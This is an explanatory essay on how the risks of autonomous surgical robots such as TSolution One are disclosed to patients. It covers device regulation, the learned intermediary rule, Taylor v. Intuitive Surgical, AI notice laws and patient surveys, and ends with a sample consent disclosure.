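Most patients having a knee replacement will hear about the robot's risks, if at all, from the surgeon who recommends the operation, and few will look up the robot's public record themselves. The surgeon can tell them only what the manufacturer and the hospital have disclosed.

### How knowledge of a risk reaches the patient

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer makes the first estimate of risk by listing the ways the robot could cause harm and estimating how likely and severe each harm would be. It then reduces the risks through safer design, protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable overall, it must tell users which significant risks remain.

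One common way to estimate the likelihood of a harm is to multiply two probabilities:

P = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the chance that a dangerous situation arises and P₂ is the chance that this situation injures the patient. Suppose a tendon slips into a bone-milling robot's path in 3% of operations, and an injury follows in 10% of those cases. The risk is then 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. The 10% depends on how often surgeons stop the robot in time, which nobody seems to have measured, so the result is less exact than it looks.

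In the EU, Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. The instructions must also include what users should tell patients about those risks. US rules require prescription device labelling to include the relevant hazards and precautions for practitioners. Neither set of rules expressly requires a figure, so the company may keep the 3 in 1,000 figure in its risk file and use the manual only to instruct surgeons to keep soft tissue clear of the cutter.

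The information can also get lost later:

| Step | What should happen | How the information can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer estimates the risk | Tests, complaints and injury reports all inform the estimate | Hospitals do not report near misses, and trials leave out difficult patients |
| Manufacturer tells users | The instructions state each significant residual risk | The manual gives a warning but not how often the harm occurs |
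| Hospital passes it on | The people who approve surgeons and train the setup team receive the warnings | The manual stays with the machine, or a notice goes only to the purchasing office |
| Surgeon tells the patient | The surgeon explains how the risk applies to this patient | The surgeon uses the consent form for a manual knee replacement |

In Europe, a knee replacement patient is entitled to more information about the implant than about the robot that cuts the bone for it. The MDR requires a card identifying the implant and a public summary of its safety, written, where relevant, so that patients can understand it. Other devices need a summary only if they are in the highest risk class, which probably doesn't include bone-milling robots.

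### The learned intermediary rule

In the United States, a manufacturer normally meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. Courts call the doctor a *learned intermediary* because the doctor knows both the product and the patient and can decide what the patient needs to know. In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*, a drug case before the Washington Supreme Court, Justice Owens (2022) wrote that every state has adopted some version of the rule.

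The opinion gives four reasons: doctors exercise independent judgment, patients rely on that judgment, doctors decide which facts to pass on, and manufacturers find it hard to reach patients directly.

These reasons only partly fit a robot such as TSolution One. A surgeon can judge independently whether a deformed knee suits the robot, but cannot inspect the cutting software and so has to repeat what the company says about it. It is also hard to argue that the company cannot reach the patient when its employee is in the operating room, as in Singapore. Even so, the Washington court refused to adopt an exception for companies that advertise drugs directly to patients, and only New Jersey has adopted one. In Washington, the rule would probably also protect a robot manufacturer that advertised to patients.

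The rule rightly leaves it to the surgeon to talk to the patient, who may have questions that a leaflet doesn't answer. It is less satisfactory on liability. If the company fully warns the surgeon and the surgeon doesn't tell the patient, the patient can sue the surgeon but usually not the company.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The most important US decision on who must receive warnings about a surgical robot concerns da Vinci, which the surgeon controls throughout the operation. In September 2008, Fred Taylor had his cancerous prostate removed with da Vinci at Harrison Medical Center in Bremerton, Washington. His urologist, Scott Bildsten, had done 80 to 100 open prostatectomies but only two with the robot, both under a proctor. Taylor's was his first robotic prostatectomy without a proctor.

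Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, describes three relevant warnings from the manufacturer. The manufacturer advised surgeons not to operate on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or who had had lower abdominal surgery. It also warned that the patient had to lie tilted steeply head down. Taylor's body mass index was 39, he had had three such operations, and his surgeon, Bildsten, did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. Bildsten knew Taylor was not an ideal candidate.

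During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor then suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent, with a colostomy bag, and could not walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

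Taylor sued the surgeon, the hospital and Intuitive, and his wife Josette continued the case after his death. The surgeon and the hospital settled. At trial, the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the judge had declined to instruct the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. In February 2017, the state's Supreme Court held by a vote of 6–3 (Associated Press, 2017) that this was an error and ordered a new trial.

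The majority relied on Washington's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital buys the product, so the manufacturer has to warn the hospital. Telling the surgeon is not enough, because surgeons have no duty to pass a manufacturer's warnings on to the hospital. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

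The hospital needs the warnings because it decides which surgeons may use the robot. Harrison gave surgeons that permission after two proctored operations, while Tacoma General required three and Swedish Medical Center four. Experts at the trial said surgeons did not become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 operations. A hospital that knew the manufacturer's advice could have required new users to start with thin patients who had never had abdominal surgery.

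The court also made such claims easier to prove. US law gives makers of products that cannot be made entirely safe, such as some vaccines, partial protection from *strict liability* (liability without proof of carelessness). The majority held that a company cannot claim this protection unless it has warned adequately. At a new trial, Josette Taylor would therefore have to show that inadequate warnings caused the harm, but not that Intuitive had been careless.

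Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital and that strict liability applied. But she thought that Intuitive owed this duty to the hospital alone, so only the hospital could sue over a breach, not Josette Taylor. Taylor had already settled with the hospital over its decision to let Bildsten use the robot.

The dissent's reasoning, though coherent, would leave the duty with little force, because a hospital has less reason than an injured patient to sue the company that services its robot. Hospitals did not ask for the duty either. The Washington State Hospital Association filed a brief supporting Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. Hospitals may also have worried that a written warning would make them easier to sue if they ignored it.

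It is harder to say whether a warning to the hospital would have saved Taylor. Bildsten had received all three warnings and went ahead with the surgery. The court accepted that a jury could treat his negligence as a *superseding cause*, an intervening act that ends the manufacturer's liability, so Intuitive could still have won at a new trial.

### After the ruling

Lawyers who represent companies disliked the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called it a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. The Washington court cited the decision with approval in *Dearinger* but did not extend it, because no hospital had bought the drug in that case.

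California has changed a different part of the rule. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024), a case about an electroconvulsive therapy machine, the state's Supreme Court kept the principle that the manufacturer warns the doctor but made it easier for patients to show that a poor warning caused their injury. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Device Warning Suits Get California Top Court Clarity* (2024) reports that patients can succeed by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person would then have declined the treatment. Boranian, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, notes that patients need not always prove that the doctor would have changed the recommendation.

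This could matter a great deal for autonomous robots. Suppose a company fails to mention that its knee-replacement robot injures a nerve in 1 in 50 operations. The surgeon testifies that she would still have recommended the robot but would have told the patient about the risk. A prudent patient could well have chosen an ordinary knee replacement instead, because the two operations give similar results. That argument would be much harder to make about a treatment with no good alternative.

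The duty to warn the hospital also matters more for these robots than for da Vinci. Many of the warnings about TSolution One concern work done by people other than the surgeon, such as taking the CT scan or pinning the leg, and the surgeon cannot be sure that they have read the manual. Hospitals outside Washington can ask for the same information in the purchase contract, including the frequencies in the manufacturer's risk file.

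### Notice laws that miss most surgical robots

Two provisions of the EU AI Act entitle people to information about the use of high-risk AI systems, but neither applies to most surgical robots. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. Both provisions cover only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Surgical robots generally count as high-risk because they are medical devices, not because Annex III lists them.

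As a result, a patient could be entitled to know that software helped decide their place in the emergency department queue, but not that a machine would cut their bone. The Act's separate rule on telling people that they are interacting with AI does little for surgical patients, because it is aimed at systems such as chatbots and these patients are usually asleep during the operation.

National consent law fills part of the gap. In Germany, for example, section 630e of the Civil Code requires doctors to explain how they will carry out a treatment and what its risks are. They must also mention alternatives if several equally suitable methods carry substantially different burdens, risks or chances of recovery. A surgeon could hardly meet these requirements without telling the patient that a robot will do the cutting.

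US states have started to require health care providers to tell patients about AI, but mostly about software that communicates or advises. Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including when it recommends treatment based on the patient's records.

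A second Texas law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, applies more directly to surgery. Since January 2026, it has required providers who use an AI system in a health service or treatment to tell the patient by the day treatment starts, except in an emergency. But the notice must say that the patient is "interacting" with AI, which is a poor description of surgery under anaesthetic. Like the EU AI Act, the law may not cover a robot that follows a fixed cutting file.

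A better law would base the duty to notify patients on what the machine does to them. A rule that requires notice when a robot uses AI would cover one that uses machine learning to hold a camera steady, but might not cover one that saws through a shin bone by itself, which patients probably care more about.

Professional guidance goes further than these statutes. In the SAGES white paper, Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain how they will divide the work with the AI, what could go wrong, and how they can check and override the AI. Surgeons should also discuss the option of treatment without AI and any difference in expected results. The paper warns that patients may have unrealistic hopes or fears from films and social media.

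*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026), a study of diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, distinguishes systems that nobody can fully explain from systems that nobody mentions to the patient. TSolution One's basic operation is easy to explain, so technical complexity would be a poor excuse for leaving its patients uninformed.

### What patients want and what they believe

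Researchers at Vanderbilt University interviewed 50 recent surgical patients between April and July 2025 about robots that perform part of an operation themselves. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, report that 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such surgery. They classed the other 44% as having low willingness, but this group included patients who were "somewhat" willing.

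Participants' willingness depended on what the robot would control. Only 14% were highly willing if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. The share was higher if it controlled the instruments: 46% in the paper's abstract and 43% in its results, a difference of one or two people. All participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot was doing the work.

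The interviewers also asked which facts patients would need in order to decide. These were some of the answers:

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the surgeon will use the robot | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| Team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that these robots work | 78% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a robot failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
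| Number of times this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| Limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| Payments between the company and the surgeon or hospital | 22% |

A majority of participants wanted 16 of the 18 items on the full list. People seldom turn down information when accepting it has no downside, so the order of the items is more useful than the percentages. Some participants compared the robot to a trainee, reasoning that if surgeons should tell patients when a trainee will do part of the operation, they should also tell them when a robot will.

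The willingness figures need more caution. In a random sample of 50, a result of 56% would be compatible with a true figure from about 42% to 69%, and this sample was not random. Only 9.7% of those invited took part, and staff began each interview by describing several benefits of the robots. Participants were also responding to an imagined operation rather than deciding whether to have a real one.

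A survey of spine patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles suggests that many people overestimate what surgical robots do. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, asked 116 patients how much of the surgery a robot could perform. Of these, 69% said most or all of it, including 17% who said all of it. Today's spine robots mainly help surgeons plan the operation and line up screws.

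The question may have inflated that figure. Some people may have taken what a robot "can" do to include future machines, and the lowest available answer was "some". But patients who had already had robotic spine surgery also misunderstood the robot's role. Of 15 such patients, eight thought a robot could do most or all of the surgery, and three were not sure whether their surgeon had used one. The survey's respondents were well educated overall, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

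Patients learn very little from the phrase "robot-assisted surgery". A da Vinci patient may wrongly think that the machine operates by itself, while a TSolution One patient may assume that the surgeon guides the cutter, and may have agreed to the surgery only because of that. Disclosure should start with who or what performs each step.

When offered the same operation from surgeons they trusted, 73% of the spine patients had no preference about using a robot, 16% wanted one and 11% did not. Wu and colleagues at Vanderbilt also found that the surgeon's recommendation would strongly influence patients. Surgeons therefore have a responsibility to be accurate, since many patients will agree to whichever method their surgeon suggests.

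### A sample disclosure for TSolution One

A plain disclosure could fit on one page. The draft below uses the published results for the robot, and the hospital would fill in the blanks:

> A robot will cut your thigh bone and shin bone to fit the new joint. Your surgeon will plan the cuts, open the knee, start the robot and watch it, then fit the joint by hand. The robot cannot tell bone from soft tissue such as tendons, so the team will hold soft tissue out of the way. Your surgeon will stay beside you and can stop the robot, but may not always react in time to prevent an injury. Sometimes the surgeon has to finish the cuts by hand, as happened with 8 of 115 patients in a US trial. The trial recorded no damage to ligaments, nerves or blood vessels, but it was too small to rule out an injury that affects 1 patient in 50. It did not include people with badly deformed knees or earlier open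 surgery on the knee. The robot usually cuts close to the plan, but we do not know whether patients walk better afterwards than they would after surgery by hand. You can choose to have this operation without the robot. Your surgeon has done ___ operations with this robot, and ___ knee replacements by hand in the past year. The software that controls the cutting last changed on ___, and surgeons here have used the new version ___ times.

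Every Vanderbilt participant expected the surgeon to be there, many of them as a safeguard, so a form that mentioned the stop button without its limits would encourage patients to rely on the button too much. Some surgeons will still object to the sentence about reacting in time, because it could frighten people.

The manufacturer should draft the general part of the page, since it has the trial data. The regulator should check the wording as part of the labelling, because the company might be tempted to call the eight switches to manual surgery "rare". The hospital should supply the local figures. The surgeon should go through the page with the patient well before the day of the operation and add anything specific to the patient's knee, such as an old fracture.

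Somebody should also test the draft on patients before using it. Patients could read it and then explain in their own words who cuts the bone and what happens if the robot stops. The draft would need rewriting if one in five got this wrong, which is the share of spine surgery patients who were unsure whether a robot had taken part in their operation.

A patient's signature on the page would not excuse a defect in the robot. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a complication does not automatically make anyone liable if it was unavoidable and the patient knew about the risk. A software defect that sends the cutter off its path is not that kind of risk. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient.

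### Updates, experience and overrides

Patients should hear about a recent change to how the robot finds or cuts the bone, especially if the manufacturer is still trying the change out in a few hospitals. The Vanderbilt participants did not want to be among the first people on whom a surgeon or hospital used a robot. A patient usually can't ask for the old software, but can ask to wait a few months or to have the operation by hand. Patients do not need to hear about every update, and a security patch that doesn't change the cutting software would only distract them.

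Disclosing the surgeon's experience is more sensitive, and US courts disagree about whether consent law requires it. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider a surgeon's limited experience when deciding whether the patient had given informed consent. The following year, in *Whiteside v. Lukson*, a Washington appeals court held that consent law did not require surgeons to disclose their inexperience with a procedure. Under that precedent, Fred Taylor may have had no legal right to know that he would be Bildsten's first unproctored robotic patient.

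Hashimoto and colleagues suggest a yes-or-no test based on the certification they propose for each AI tool. Not telling a patient that this certification is missing could breach the patient's right to informed consent. A certificate is easy to check, but its value depends largely on the requirements for earning it. Bildsten's hospital allowed him to use the robot after two supervised operations, so Taylor would have learned almost nothing from a similar certificate and much more from the number of operations Bildsten had done with the robot.

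One objection to telling patients how experienced their surgeon is is that they will avoid beginners, who then can't learn. Hospitals can address this by having an experienced proctor present for a beginner's early cases and telling patients so. For a bone-milling robot, the number of manual operations the surgeon has done recently also matters, because the patient will depend on the surgeon's manual skill if the robot stops halfway.

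Override rates are poorly suited to consent forms, because patients could not tell whether a high rate reflected an unreliable robot or a careful surgeon. The share of operations that surgeons finished by hand is easier to understand, but estimating it reliably takes many cases. If the true rate is 7%, as in the American trial, a hospital still has about a 23% chance of seeing no such case in its first 20 operations, so it should not advertise that result as a perfect record. Until a hospital has a few hundred cases, the pooled figure from many hospitals is a better guide.

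Patients have a much stronger claim to know about overrides in their own operation. If the surgeon stopped the robot during a knee replacement because a tendon was slipping towards the cutter, the surgeon should tell the patient at the first visit afterwards, even if the tendon is fine. The patient may need the other knee replaced one day and would then have to decide whether to use the robot again.
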